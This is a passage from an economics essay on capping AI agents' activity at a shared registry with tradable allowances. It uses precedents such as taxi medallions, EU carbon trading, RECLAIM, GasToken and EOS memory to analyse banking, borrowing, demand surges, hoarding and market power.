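Then Uber and Lyft arrived, and because their drivers didn't need medallions, the cap on yellow cabs no longer limited the number of cars competing for passengers. By May 2021, after the pandemic had also reduced travel in the city, the average medallion sold for $79,106, a fall of 94 per cent. The recovery since then has been weak. In October 2025 a medallion cost about $115,000, up from $90,000 a year earlier, according to *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025).

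Owners' debts did not fall with the price of medallions. Documented's *NYC Yellow Taxi Medallion Crisis, Explained* (2021) reported that more medallion owners went bankrupt in 2019 than in 2015, 2016 and 2017 together. The news site THE CITY found that lenders foreclosed on 253 medallions in three months, even after the city had started a relief programme. AP's *NYC announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* (2022) reported that the city, a drivers' union and the largest lender agreed that year to reduce the debts of 3,000 drivers, who owed $550,000 on average, to at most $200,000 each. The city paid $30,000 of each reduced debt and guaranteed the rest.

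By the end of 2024, debt forgiveness for 2,042 owners totaled $473 million, or about $232,000 each, according to the *OFS Annual Report 2024* of the TLC, the city's taxi regulator. But New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reported that some lenders refused to take part and that hundreds of drivers were still waiting for help that September.

The same thing could happen at the registry. If the right to send a million requests a day is priced at $18,000 a day and interest is 5 per cent, a permanent right is worth about $131 million. If D enters within the cap, that value nearly doubles. Suppose instead that D reaches the registry through a channel that the regulator doesn't count, and wins customers from A, B and C until those three want only 90 million requests a day between them. Their allowances are then worth nothing, and anyone who borrowed $131 million to buy a permanent right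 still owes the money. The registry fails anyway, because it receives D's 40 million requests on top of the 90 million under the cap.

Permanent licences also make the cap harder to change. Owners who borrowed to buy them lose money whenever the regulator issues more, and they can reasonably say they paid the market price. Expiring allowances limit that loss to the time left before they expire.

### Whether the cap should grow with the number of agents

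New agents don't add to the registry's capacity, so their arrival alone is no reason to raise a cap that keeps it from failing. If harm instead rises gradually with the number of requests, new agents are a reason to raise the cap, because each request it blocks is now worth more. In the earlier example, one more million requests does $18,000 of harm when the total is 90 million. If that harm rises by $200 with each further million, D's arrival raises the best cap from 90 million to about 114 million. If it rises by $900, the best cap is about 102 million.

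A regulator that expects growth can keep the cap fixed, raise it on a preannounced schedule, or index it (tie it by formula to a measured quantity). In the table, the number of operators doubles each year while the mix of costs stays the same. Each cell gives the requests received, in millions, and the price per million, in thousands of dollars.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
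| Requests operators want (millions) | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Fixed cap | 90 at 18 | 90 at 53 | 90 at 105 |
| Cap that rises 20 per cent a year | 90 at 18 | 108 at 40 | 130 at 71 |
| Cap indexed to the number of operators | 90 at 18 | 180 at 18 | 360 at 18 |

The fixed cap keeps the registry running, but it prices out operators like A within a year and operators like B within two.

Indexing the cap to the number of operators keeps the price steady but leaves total activity without a fixed limit. If the registry fails above 100 million requests, it would fail in the first year under this cap. Indexing to the number of agents would be worse, because operators could raise the cap by starting agents that do nothing.

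The scheduled rise works if the registry adds capacity at the same rate. If the new servers arrive late, the cap reaches 108 million while the registry can still handle only 100 million. The regulator could avoid this by indexing the cap to capacity, for example at 90 per cent of the load the registry handled in its latest test, so that the cap would rise only once the servers were working. Operators would then know less about future supply than under a schedule, but the regulator could publish its plans for expanding the registry to help them predict it. For harms without a measurable capacity, a schedule may be the best option available. Plan A, one of the 2026 proposals for AI compute, has a growth cap.

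Europe's cap also follows a schedule, but it falls each year by 4.3 per cent of a fixed reference amount, and by 4.4 per cent from 2028, however many factories open. The Commission added about 2.4 million allowances for 2026 when the scheme began to cover methane and nitrous oxide from ships. A cap on agent activity should likewise rise when the regulator starts to count activity that was already going on, but not when a newcomer enters a market the cap already covers.

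Governments can change a cap's schedule after setting it. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline to 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, because the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040. Sandbag calculates that this change alone would add 1,099 million allowances by 2040.

Singapore has raised its vehicle cap because LTA judged that a new road-pricing system would let the roads take more cars without gridlock. The system would give LTA better traffic data and let it introduce charges quickly where congestion built up, according to the government's explanation in the Leader of the Opposition's *Review of zero vehicle growth policy, vehicle quota system and rebates* (2024). In February 2025 LTA began to release up to about 20,000 extra certificates over several years, equal to 2 per cent of all vehicles.

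## Saving allowances and borrowing them from the future

A schedule like Europe's fixes how many allowances the regulator issues in each period, but the amount of activity in a period can still vary if operators can save unused allowances for later (banking) or use future allowances now (borrowing).

Suppose the registry's operators want to send 120 million requests today and 140 million tomorrow, and the regulator issues 90 million allowances each day. If allowances expire at midnight, a million of them cost $18,000 today and $30,000 tomorrow. Anyone who could keep a million overnight would gain $12,000. If the regulator permits banking, operators therefore save some of today's allowances for tomorrow until the two prices are equal.

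| | Without banking | With banking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent today (millions) | 90 | 80 |
| Requests sent tomorrow (millions) | 90 | 100 |
| Price today (thousand dollars per million) | 18 | 24 |
| Price tomorrow (thousand dollars per million) | 30 | 24 |
| Cost of cutting (thousand dollars) | 270 + 750 = 1,020 | 480 + 480 = 960 |

Operators send 180 million requests over the two days with or without banking. Banking saves them $60,000 because they make more of their cuts on the day when cuts are cheaper.

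### Why the price rises with interest

Over longer periods, savers also have to consider interest. Money in a savings account grows, but a stored allowance remains one allowance, so people hold it only if they expect its price to grow at least as fast as the money would. If they expected faster growth, they would buy more allowances and push up today's price. If they expected slower growth, they would sell. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, derived the result formally. While a bank of allowances exists,

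pₜ₊₁ = (1 + r)pₜ,

where pₜ is the price in period t and r is the interest rate per period. The price can rise more slowly only when operators have used up their savings and can't borrow. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, a survey of this research, call the equation Hotelling's rule, the name economists use for the same result about oil and other exhaustible resources.

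At 5 per cent a year, a price of $24,000 rises by about three dollars overnight, so the equal prices in the table are almost exact. Over ten years it rises by 63 per cent.

Real prices also jump when news changes what people expect. Banking softens many of these jumps because operators can save allowances when prices are low and use them when prices are high. Hasegawa and Salant describe simulations of carbon markets in which banking made prices less volatile and brought the benefits of a cap close to those of a tax for the first ten to twenty years.

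### Surges after a period of saving

In the two-day example, the registry receives 100 million requests tomorrow, the most it can handle without failing. If demand rose by more than 20 million from one day to the next, banking would take the load over that limit.

Operators who save allowances for longer can create larger surges. If they save 10 million allowances a day for five days, they can send 140 million requests on the sixth. They would choose to save this much if they wanted to send 120 million requests on each of the first five days and 180 million on the sixth, perhaps because of a tax deadline. Banking would save them $900,000 over the six days, but the registry would crash on the sixth day, when they most needed it.

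The same saving can be harmless when harm accumulates. Suppose an ombudsman's office has a long backlog and can handle 100 complaints a day, and the cap is also 100. Operators save 10 allowances a day for five days and then file 150 complaints on the sixth. Staff use the quieter days to clear old cases, so the backlog is shorter until the end of the sixth day, when it is as long as it would have been without banking. But if the office had no backlog, staff would be idle for part of each quiet day, and the surge would leave 50 people waiting.

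Between these cases, the choice depends on the same slopes as Weitzman's choice between a charge and a cap. Hasegawa and Salant report a 2001 result by Yates and Cronshaw for two periods with straight-line marginal costs and harm. Under certain conditions, trading between periods is worthwhile only if marginal harm is less steep than marginal cost. The registry's marginal cost rises by $600 with each million requests cut. If marginal harm rises by $200 with each million requests made, moving 10 million requests from today to tomorrow adds $20,000 of harm, less than the $60,000 that operators save. If it rises by $900, the move adds $90,000 of harm, more than operators save, so banking isn't worthwhile.

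### Borrowing

Borrowing moves activity earlier. If operators wanted 140 million requests today and 120 million tomorrow, they would borrow 10 million of tomorrow's allowances and save the same $60,000.

Interest gives operators a reason to borrow even if demand never changes. Suppose operators want to send 120 million requests a day for twenty years, the cap is 90 million a day, and they can borrow freely against any future year. Rubin's rule requires the price to rise by 5 per cent a year, so it starts below $18,000 and ends above it. In the first year the price is about $10,900 and operators send 102 million requests a day. In the last year it is about $27,500 and they send 74 million. The average is 90 million, as the regulator intended, but the registry is overloaded throughout the first two years.

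In *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, Kling and Rubin (1997) show that the best level of pollution is constant when costs and harm stay the same from year to year and harm depends on current pollution. Firms that can freely bank and borrow permits instead pollute too much early on, and Kling and Rubin suggest that such a scheme could even be worse than no regulation.

Their remedy is to pay and charge interest in allowances. At 5 per cent, an operator that borrows 100 allowances for a year owes 105, and one that saves 100 gets 105 back. The money price then stays level, and the registry's operators have no reason to shift requests between years. Kling and Rubin caution that this works only if the marginal harm curve is a straight line that stays the same over time. Threshold harm doesn't meet that condition, and an annual rate of 5 per cent would hardly affect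 anyone's decision to move requests by a day.

*Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* (Leiby and Rubin, 2001) argues that when harm accumulates, the right exchange rate for allowances between periods depends on how much damage the accumulated stock does now and later, and on how quickly it decays. To set that rate, the regulator must also know the firms' combined costs. Leiby and Rubin acknowledge that a regulator with that much information might prefer to issue the right number of allowances each period and forbid banking and borrowing.

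Borrowers may also fail to repay. If operators borrow 10 million allowances a day for thirty days, they owe 300 million, more than three days of the registry's entire cap. When a borrower goes bankrupt, the regulator has to take allowances from everyone else or let total activity exceed the cap. A firm that runs agents on rented computers may leave almost nothing to sell, whereas a bankrupt steelmaker leaves a plant. An operator could also set up a subsidiary to borrow allowances, use them and close. Requiring a cash deposit for each borrowed allowance would reduce this risk.

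Solvent borrowers have a reason to lobby for a higher cap. At $24,000 per million, those 300 million allowances cost $7.2 million to repay, so a higher cap that halved the price would save the borrowers $3.6 million. Savers have a reason to defend the cap, because a lower price would reduce the value of the allowances they hold. Paco del Villar, an economist whose nonprofit buys and retires power companies' allowances, expects financial institutions that hold allowances to sue if a government raises a cap arbitrarily.

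Many schemes forbid borrowing but allow it in practice within a compliance period. Hasegawa and Salant point out that a firm that has to surrender allowances once a year can be short of them for most of that year. In their comparison of programmes, RGGI's compliance periods lasted three years. California's carbon market also had three-year periods, but firms had to surrender 30 per cent of what they owed each year. In Europe, firms could cover one year's emissions with allowances issued for the next. A climate bill that passed the American House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law would have charged interest on allowances borrowed from two to five years ahead.

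### The American sulphur bank

The sulphur dioxide programme let power companies bank unlimited allowances but not borrow from future years. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered only the most polluting plants. A stricter national cap followed in 2000, so companies had good reason to cut emissions early and save allowances. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) credits banking with reducing emissions sooner than expected, and cites evidence that companies spread their cuts over time at close to the lowest cost.

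Companies later used their saved allowances to exceed the annual cap legally. The cap was 8.95 million tons, but power plants emitted 10.2 million in 2004, and emissions didn't fall to the cap until 2007. The timing mattered little for acid rain, but at the registry the same 14 per cent excess would bring nearly 103 million requests a day and cause an outage.

Saved allowances were also vulnerable to changes in the law. In 2005 the government adopted a rule that would have made plants in many eastern states surrender three allowances for each ton instead of one. Companies could use their old allowances under the new rule, so the price rose in anticipation, peaking above $1,200 that year. Hurricanes and damaged railway lines also pushed up the price by disrupting supplies of gas and low-sulphur coal.

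The price had already fallen a long way when a court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and that day the price dropped from $315 to $115. The court later let the rule stand while the government wrote a replacement, but the replacement greatly restricted trading between states. Allowances for immediate use sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction and, according to del Villar, for one cent at the 2025 auction.

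A company that had saved allowances for years lost almost all of their value. Fear of such a loss could be enough to overload the registry. If operators had saved 50 million allowances and heard that the regulator might cancel them, they would have no reason to cut back on requests, so on an ordinary day they would send all 120 million they wanted.

### Europe's worthless allowances and its reserve

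In the first phase of Europe's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, firms couldn't carry allowances over into the second phase. By 2007 they had more than they expected to use, and the price fell to about ten American cents, according to del Villar.

In the registry example, the ban on banking affects both the price and the number of requests. Suppose operators want to make only 80 million requests today and 140 million tomorrow. Without banking, 10 million of today's allowances go unused and the price is zero. With banking, operators save 30 million allowances for tomorrow and today's price is $12,000. The higher price rewards operators for cutting requests on a quiet day, but the saved allowances let them make 120 million requests tomorrow.

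Europe allowed firms to carry allowances forward from the second phase, and they took 1.75 billion into the third, which began in 2013. The Latvian Presidency, which led negotiations among EU governments in 2015, reported that a surplus of about 2.1 billion allowances in 2013 had significantly weakened the carbon price. Banking kept the price above zero, but a price of around €6 gave firms little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

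The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation, which are those that firms and others still hold after covering past emissions. It then uses a formula to adjust how many allowances are auctioned over twelve months. The table gives the rules from the Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

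| Allowances in circulation | Change in the number auctioned |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Reduced by 24 per cent of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Reduced by the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Fewer than 400 million | Increased by 100 million from the reserve |

At the end of 2025, 1,023 million allowances were in circulation, so from September 2026 to August 2027, 190 million go into the reserve instead of to auction.

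Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a threshold, which it fixed at 400 million from 2024. It has cancelled more than 3 billion so far. In April 2026, with energy prices high, the Commission proposed to stop these cancellations, but in October EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to keep them and raise the threshold to 700 million, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reported. The Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The 400 million threshold applies until the new decision enters into force.

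The reserve doesn't take away allowances that firms have already saved or limit how many they can use at once. It also reacts slowly, since a surplus at the end of December doesn't affect auctions until the following September. Emissions averaged about 1.5 billion tonnes a year from 2013 to 2025, so the allowances in circulation could cover roughly eight months. A bank of the same relative size at the registry would contain about 22 billion allowances, enough to overload the registry every day for more than five years.

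RGGI has lowered later caps to offset its surplus of saved allowances. This suits harm that accumulates, because it reduces the eventual total. But like Europe's reserve, it does not prevent holders from all using their saved allowances at once.

### Saving computing power

A registry allowance saved for a year still permits one request, but a computing allowance saved that long permits more work than it did at first, because algorithms improve. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the estimate mentioned earlier, and operators save a tenth of their computing allowances each month for eighteen months, then use everything in the nineteenth. They would have 2.8 months' worth of allowances and could do 11.2 times as much work as one month's cap originally permitted. Faster chips increase this further if the allowance counts chips or hours of use, but not if it counts operations.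 Plan A raises the related question of how much compute may build up under a cap.

Operators may not save so much. If they have a fixed set of jobs, better algorithms will let them do those jobs with fewer allowances later, so the price of allowances may fall and saving them may lose money. Saving pays if better algorithms make so many new jobs worthwhile that demand for allowances grows.

The regulator could keep the amount of work constant by halving the value of saved allowances every nine months and shrinking the cap at the same rate. To do this, the regulator would need a reliable measure of efficiency for agents' everyday use of models, but the nine-month estimate comes from training. If the regulator tightened only the rules for new allowances, operators would stock up on old ones before each change, much as power companies saved sulphur allowances before 2000.

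Ethereum users found a way to save computing capacity even though the network had no allowances to bank. Storing data on Ethereum uses gas, and the network used to refund some gas to users who deleted data, to encourage deletion. Through a scheme called GasToken, users stored useless data when gas was cheap and deleted it when gas was expensive, using the refund to pay for part of another transaction.

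The refund rules made this a wasteful form of saving. Shortly before they changed, filling one storage slot used about 22,000 units of gas, and emptying it later returned a net of only about 10,000. Saving was therefore worthwhile only if the price of gas more than doubled. Automated trading programs nonetheless used it often, according to *EIP-3529* (Buterin and Swende, 2021), the proposal that ended the practice.

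Buterin and Swende accepted that moving capacity from cheap periods to expensive ones had benefits. But the useless data burdened every computer on the network. Refunds also allowed a block to contain nearly twice as much computation as its official limit, because a refund could cover up to half the gas a transaction used, which made room for more transactions in the same block.

The proposal cut the main refund from 15,000 units of gas to 4,800, too little to make saving worthwhile, and limited refunds to a fifth of a transaction's gas. It took effect in August 2021 in the London upgrade, which *London Mainnet Announcement* (Beiko, 2021) scheduled for block 12,965,000. Existing gas tokens became worthless. *Overclocking Blocks with Gas Refunds* explains that the remaining refunds still distort the count of gas against the block limit. A transaction that uses 45 million units and gets the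 maximum refund counts as only 36 million. A further proposal would keep refunds for users but count the full amount against the limit.

### Rules that limit surges

The table compares several rules for the earlier example of five ordinary days followed by a busy sixth. It assumes that operators foresee the busy day and that interest is negligible.

| Rule | Requests on the sixth day (millions) | Cost of cutting over six days (thousand dollars) |
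|---|---|---|
| Daily compliance, no banking | 90 | 3,780 |
| At most 5 million allowances in the bank | 95 | 3,609 |
| At most 10 million allowances in the bank | 100 | 3,456 |
| Saved allowances lose 20 per cent of their value each night | 116 (outage) | 3,404 |
| Allowances expire at the end of their second day | 140 (outage) | 2,880 |
| One six-day compliance period | 140 (outage) | 2,880 |
| Unlimited banking | 140 (outage) | 2,880 |

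Expiry after two days makes no difference here. Operators use their oldest allowances first, so the ones they save are always the newest. By the fifth night they still hold 50 million, all issued that day. Expiry prevents savings from building up for years, but it prevents a sudden surge only if allowances expire on the day of issue.

A nightly discount reduces the surge but does not limit its size. It costs operators almost as much as a bank limit of 10 million but does not prevent the registry from failing. Discounts are more useful for harm that rises gradually. An American programme for nitrogen oxides applied a discount only when the use of saved allowances exceeded a threshold, so firms could draw on a small bank at full value.

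A long compliance period has the same effect as unlimited banking, and it also lets the surge come first. Daily compliance avoids this, but the price triples to $54,000 on the sixth day, and requests can still bunch within a few hours. Daily surrender would be burdensome for a power station, but a registry that already counts requests automatically could deduct allowances as the requests arrive. RECLAIM, a pollution market around Los Angeles known for a price spike, used overlapping compliance periods that allowed only limited saving and borrowing.

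For a service with a known breaking point, the regulator can limit the total number of allowances that all operators hold in savings. Each operator would then need a share of that limit, which it could trade. Alternatively, the regulator could let operators save more but limit how many saved allowances they may use in one day. This would let them prepare for a busy week as well as a single busy day.

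Either limit has to leave room for metering errors. If the metered total has a standard error of 4 million requests, the registry has a 50 per cent chance of failing on the sixth day with a bank of 10 million. Reducing the bank to 5 million lowers that chance to about 11 per cent and costs operators another $153,000. Without any banking, the chance would be 0.6 per cent.

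## Hoarding and market power in allowance markets

A limit on saved allowances keeps operators from using too many at once. An owner can also do damage by holding too many allowances instead of using or selling them.

An operator may prudently save allowances for requests it expects to send later. A speculator buys them hoping that events will push the price up. Someone with a large stock may withhold part of it from sale to raise the price of the rest, and a firm may buy allowances it doesn't need to keep a competitor short. In every case the regulator sees an account with many unused allowances. To tell the motives apart, it can ask whether the holding would still make sense if its owner were too small to move the price. Saving and speculation would still make sense, and both can help by carrying allowances from cheap days to expensive ones. Withholding and shutting out rivals are profitable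 only for owners with market power, which is the ability to change the price through their own trades.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a trader with no agents of its own holds H million of the registry's 90 million allowances, which expire at the end of the day. If it keeps w million off the market, operators have to cut 30 + w million requests instead of 30 million. Each further million cut raises the price by $600. In thousands of dollars, the price and the trader's revenue are

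p = 18 + 0.6w

revenue = (H − w)(18 + 0.6w).

Holding back the first million allowances costs the trader about $18,000 in lost sales and adds $600 to the price of each million it still sells. Withholding is therefore profitable only if the trader holds more than 30 million allowances, a third of the cap. A trader with H million allowances, where H is above 30, profits most by withholding (H − 30)/2 million.

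A trader with 60 million allowances earns the most by withholding 15 million. This raises the price to $27,000 per million and the trader's daily revenue from $1,080,000 to $1,215,000. Operators lose $472,500 a day, because they pay the trader $135,000 more and spend an extra $337,500 on cutting their requests. The registry receives 75 million requests a day instead of 90 million, which does little good if it already works well at 90 million.

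The threshold of a third equals the elasticity of demand for allowances, which is the percentage by which operators reduce their use when the price rises by 1 per cent. At $18,000, a 1 per cent rise reduces requests by a third of 1 per cent. The less operators respond to the price, the smaller the share a trader needs to profit from withholding. Suppose the price is still $18,000 but operators have already dropped the requests they could easily do without, so that each further million cut raises the price by $1,800. Anyone with more than 10 million allowances, a ninth of the cap, then profits from withholding. A trader with 60 million would hold back 25 million, raise the price to $63,000 and more than double its revenue.

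If nearly every request is instead worth about 2 cents, as might happen when operators run copies of the same agent, nobody can push the price much above that. AI agents could create either kind of demand, depending on what they are doing.

The threshold also changes from day to day. With the original costs, it equals the number of requests operators must cut to meet the cap. On a quiet day, when operators want to send only 100 million requests, a trader with more than 10 million allowances can gain by withholding. On a busy day, when they want to send 140 million, the trader needs more than 50 million allowances.

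These figures assume that the trader already has its allowances. A trader that had to buy all 60 million would profit only if it paid less than $20,250 per million on average, and owners who guessed the plan would hold out for more. Hoarding is therefore easiest for someone who received allowances free or can buy them without attracting attention.

Owners also lose less by withholding allowances if they can save them for later. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) describes a model of a market that starts with a large stock of permits and uses it up over several years. In a numerical example, one large firm and a group of small ones have the same costs. If the large firm owns the whole stock, it sells too slowly, and the initial price is 55 per cent higher and total costs 28 per cent higher than in a competitive market. If the small firms own the stock, the large firm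 can hardly push the price down, because they know it will buy more later. The initial price falls by only about 4 per cent.

### Operators that use allowances as well as trade them

An operator that holds many allowances may also need many. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small firms that take the price as given. The dominant firm chooses how many permits to buy or sell, anticipating that the small firms will then trade among themselves until the price equals their marginal cost of cutting emissions.

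Suppose A is the dominant operator at the registry, and B and C take the price as given. Write x for the number of allowances A sells, in millions, with a negative x if it buys. Each extra million it sells lowers the price by $1,500, so in thousands of dollars p′(x) is −1.5. A does best when

p(x) + x·p′(x) = A's marginal cost of cutting.

The left side is what A earns from selling another million allowances, minus what it loses because the price falls on the others it sells. If A neither buys nor sells, x is zero and the condition becomes p = marginal cost, as in a competitive market. This happens when A's allocation is 22 million, the number of requests it would send in a competitive market. If A receives more, it sells too few allowances and the price is too high. If it receives less, it buys too few and the price is too low.

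| Allowances A receives (millions) | 0 | 22 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances A trades (millions) | buys 13.75 | none | sells 5 | sells 40 |
| Requests A sends (millions) | 13.75 | 22 | 25 | 40 |
| Price (thousand dollars per million) | 5.6 | 18 | 22.5 | 60 |
| Combined cost of cutting (thousand dollars) | 355 | 270 | 281 | 1,200 |
| Net cost to A (thousand dollars) | 422 | 162 | 0 | −2,400 |
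| Net cost to A in a competitive market (thousand dollars) | 558 | 162 | 18 | −1,062 |

In the last column, A sends every request it wants and still leaves 10 million allowances unused. If A couldn't influence the price, Montgomery's theorem implies that it would instead cut its requests to 22 million and sell its remaining allowances.

A's effect on the combined cost of cutting depends less on the size of its allocation than on how far that allocation is from the number of allowances it uses. With 30 million allowances, a third of the cap, A raises the combined cost by only 4 per cent. The increase grows with the square of the gap between allocation and use, until A has so many allowances that it leaves some unused.

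In the American sulphur market, four firms received 43 per cent of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no sign of market power. The four firms bought heavily from 2000 onwards, so they had not been holding a surplus to sell at a high price. Two large buyers, American Electric Power and Southern Company, had also each sold more than a million allowances by the end of 2000, which a buyer trying to keep the price down would not do. Neither study directly compared prices with the firms' marginal costs, which would be a stronger test.

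In principle, a regulator could prevent the problem by giving each large operator exactly as many allowances as it would use in a competitive market. Montero points out that regulators rarely know enough to do this, and that politics would get in the way even if they did.

Auctions don't automatically solve this problem either. Montero shows that a large firm may do better by bidding nothing and buying from the winners afterwards. If B and C bought all 90 million allowances, A would be in the situation shown in the first column of the table and would pay $136,000 a day less than if it had bid honestly.

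### Raising a rival's costs

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added a second motive to Hahn's model. A large firm that competes for customers with firms that need permits may sell fewer permits, or buy more, to raise those firms' costs. This can reduce or worsen the distortion in Hahn's model. For example, a firm that would otherwise buy too few permits might buy closer to the right number.

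Buying up allowances is often an expensive way to hurt a rival. Suppose operator D has joined the registry, so a million allowances cost $35,000, and each million taken off the market raises that price by $500. C and D both sell property reports that take ten requests each, and D's costs set the price of a report. If C buys a million allowances and leaves them unused, each of D's reports costs half a cent more to produce. C sells about 3.4 million reports a day, so it earns an extra $17,000 but spends $35,000. Most of the effect falls on A and B, which don't compete with C.

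The tactic works better for a firm that needs few allowances itself. If C's agents reused earlier answers and needed only one request per report, C could sell 34 million reports with the same number of requests. The extra half cent on each would bring in $171,000.

Montero doubts that regulators could detect this motive from trading records. A firm that wants to raise the price of its product also produces less, which leaves it with more permits to sell. In his example, this and other effects exactly cancel the motive to hold permits back, so the firm raises prices in both markets but trades the same number of permits as a firm with power only in the permit market.

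### The RECLAIM price spike

Credits in the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) suddenly became very expensive after years of quiet trading, and economists still disagree about whether manipulation contributed. The program began in 1994 and capped nitrogen oxide emissions from more than 350 industrial sites around Los Angeles. Each credit permitted one pound of emissions in a stated year. The regulator issued fewer credits each year, but the total still exceeded emissions until 1999.

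NOx credits for 2000 cost an average of $4,284 a ton when firms traded them in 1999, and over $45,000 a ton in 2000, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001). South Coast AQMD, the region's air-quality regulator, blamed scarcity, because high demand for electricity had brought old boilers without pollution controls back into use. Power producers received about 14 per cent of the credits for 2000, but they bought 67 per cent of the credits that expired that December and were sold for money.

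Other firms had few credits to spare. Credits had been so cheap that many firms didn't start installing pollution controls until the price soared. EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002) found that the regulator had warned that emissions would soon catch up with the supply of credits, but that most firms didn't act in time.

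Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, suspected that some power companies were willing to pay high prices for emission credits because doing so helped them raise electricity prices. In California's electricity market, the most expensive bid needed to meet demand set the price for all suppliers. Some plants emitted more than five pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and others only a tenth of a pound. If credits rose by $10 a pound, a megawatt-hour would cost $50 more at a plant that emitted five pounds, $1 more at a plant that emitted a tenth of a pound, and nothing more outside the Los Angeles region, where plants needed no credits. A company that owned all three could bid high at the dirtiest plant, justify the bid by the cost of credits, and collect the higher electricity price at the other two.

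To test this idea, Kolstad and Wolak examined 1,792 credit trades. Companies with power plants both inside and outside the region paid 21 to 27 per cent more than other buyers for 2000 credits and 25 to 30 per cent more for 2001 credits, but no more for earlier years. The average trade shrank from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, as one would expect if some buyers wanted only enough to justify a bid. The costs implied by the companies' electricity bids rose in step with the price of fuel, but by less than the price of credits.

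Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive", partly because limits on transmission lines may have required some of the dirtier plants to run. Montero offers another possible explanation, that power companies in a hurry to produce had less bargaining power than other buyers, though he thinks it doesn't fit all the evidence on bids. He also asks how a company could have justified always paying at the high end of the range.

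Scarcity probably explains most of the spike, because a premium of less than a third is small beside a tenfold rise. Firms negotiated trades privately, so a company could overpay without raising the price for everyone else. But even a modest premium could have cost electricity customers a great deal if it helped justify higher bids. A company didn't need a large share of the credits to use this tactic, so a holding limit would not have prevented it.

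The price peaked at $62 a pound, or $124,000 a ton, in February 2001. That May, South Coast AQMD restricted trading by power producers, required them to install pollution controls, and made firms disclose trades sooner. Totals in the agency's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003) imply an average price of about $34,000 a ton in 2001 and $5,600 in 2002. This fall doesn't settle the dispute, because the new rules removed both the extra demand and the companies with a reason to overpay.

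### Memory rights on EOS

EOS, a blockchain network that launched in 2018, created a market in the memory of the computers that run it. Developers have to buy the right to store their programs' data in that memory, and even opening an account requires about four kilobytes.

An early version of the rules let owners resell memory only for the price they had paid. EOSIO, the software's official site, said this was meant to discourage hoarding, but the rule also gave people who had bought cheaply no reason to sell when others needed memory. The next version let owners buy and sell at a market price, set by a formula that raised it steeply as memory ran out. The announcement predicted that traders might buy memory if they expected shortages.

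CryptoSlate's *EOS Block Producers Vote to Raise RAM Supply* (2018) reported that hoarders and speculators held nearly 85 per cent of the EOS network's memory and that developers could not get what they needed. On 4 July 2018 a megabyte cost about 715 EOS, the network's currency, or roughly $6,455. The report doesn't show how many owners were betting on a shortage and how many were trying to create one. Speculation on that scale could have priced out developers even if no owner was trying to create a shortage.

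The network's block producers, who run its main computers, could add memory by vote. In late July, 15 of the 21 voted to double the supply from 64 to 128 gigabytes. The price was soon about 235 EOS per megabyte, two-thirds below its level at the start of the month. Little of the new memory could have arrived by then, because the network was adding only a kilobyte per block, or about 120 kilobytes a minute, and would need more than a year to double the supply. Since the price depended on how much memory people had reserved, owners must have sold some back, and the prospect of new supply gave them a reason to sell.

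Memory remained expensive enough to affect what people built. *XBlock-EOS* (2020), an analysis of the network's first 89.8 million blocks, counted 5,594 programs, far fewer than on Ethereum, and attributed the difference to the price of memory.

Adding supply is a good way to counter hoarding when the resource can grow, but a regulator with a hard cap can promise extra allowances only up to the level at which the service fails.

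### Safeguards and their costs

A holding limit of 30 million allowances would stop a trader from profitably withholding on an ordinary day at the registry. The limit has to apply to the beneficial owner, whoever ultimately gets the profit, because anyone can open several accounts. Two independent trading firms with 30 million allowances each would gain nothing by withholding, but a person who owned both could hold back 15 million and earn the extra $135,000. Independent firms could do the same by colluding, which trading software may learn to do without instructions.

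The same limit is too loose on days when demand is low. If operators want to send only 100 million requests, a trader with 30 million allowances can double the price, from $6,000 to $12,000, by withholding 10 million. A much lower limit would also restrict speculators who buy when allowances are cheap and sell when they are scarce.

Holding limits can also hurt operators that need many allowances. If no owner could acquire more than 30 million a day, A, B and C would each end up with exactly 30 million, and C would have to cut 10 million requests instead of 3 million. The operators' combined cost of cutting would rise from $270,000 to $450,000, the same as if they couldn't trade at all. Hahn's result suggests limiting only the allowances an operator holds beyond its own use. California's carbon market takes a similar approach. It limits holdings, but lets firms exceed the limit with allowances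 they have set aside for their own emissions and can no longer sell.

A purchase limit at auctions, like RGGI's 25 per cent, is easier to enforce because the regulator sees every bid. But a company can still buy more from other winners later, so the limit only slows hoarding.

Disclosure makes it harder to build up a large holding cheaply, because owners who notice the buying will raise their prices. But it can also help colluding firms check that their partners are keeping to an agreement. The regulator could reduce the risk of collusion by collecting data on every owner's holdings but publishing only totals and recent prices. Kolstad and Wolak recommend regular anonymous trading at a single price, which would have made it harder for a company to overpay on a few small trades without affecting the rest of the market.

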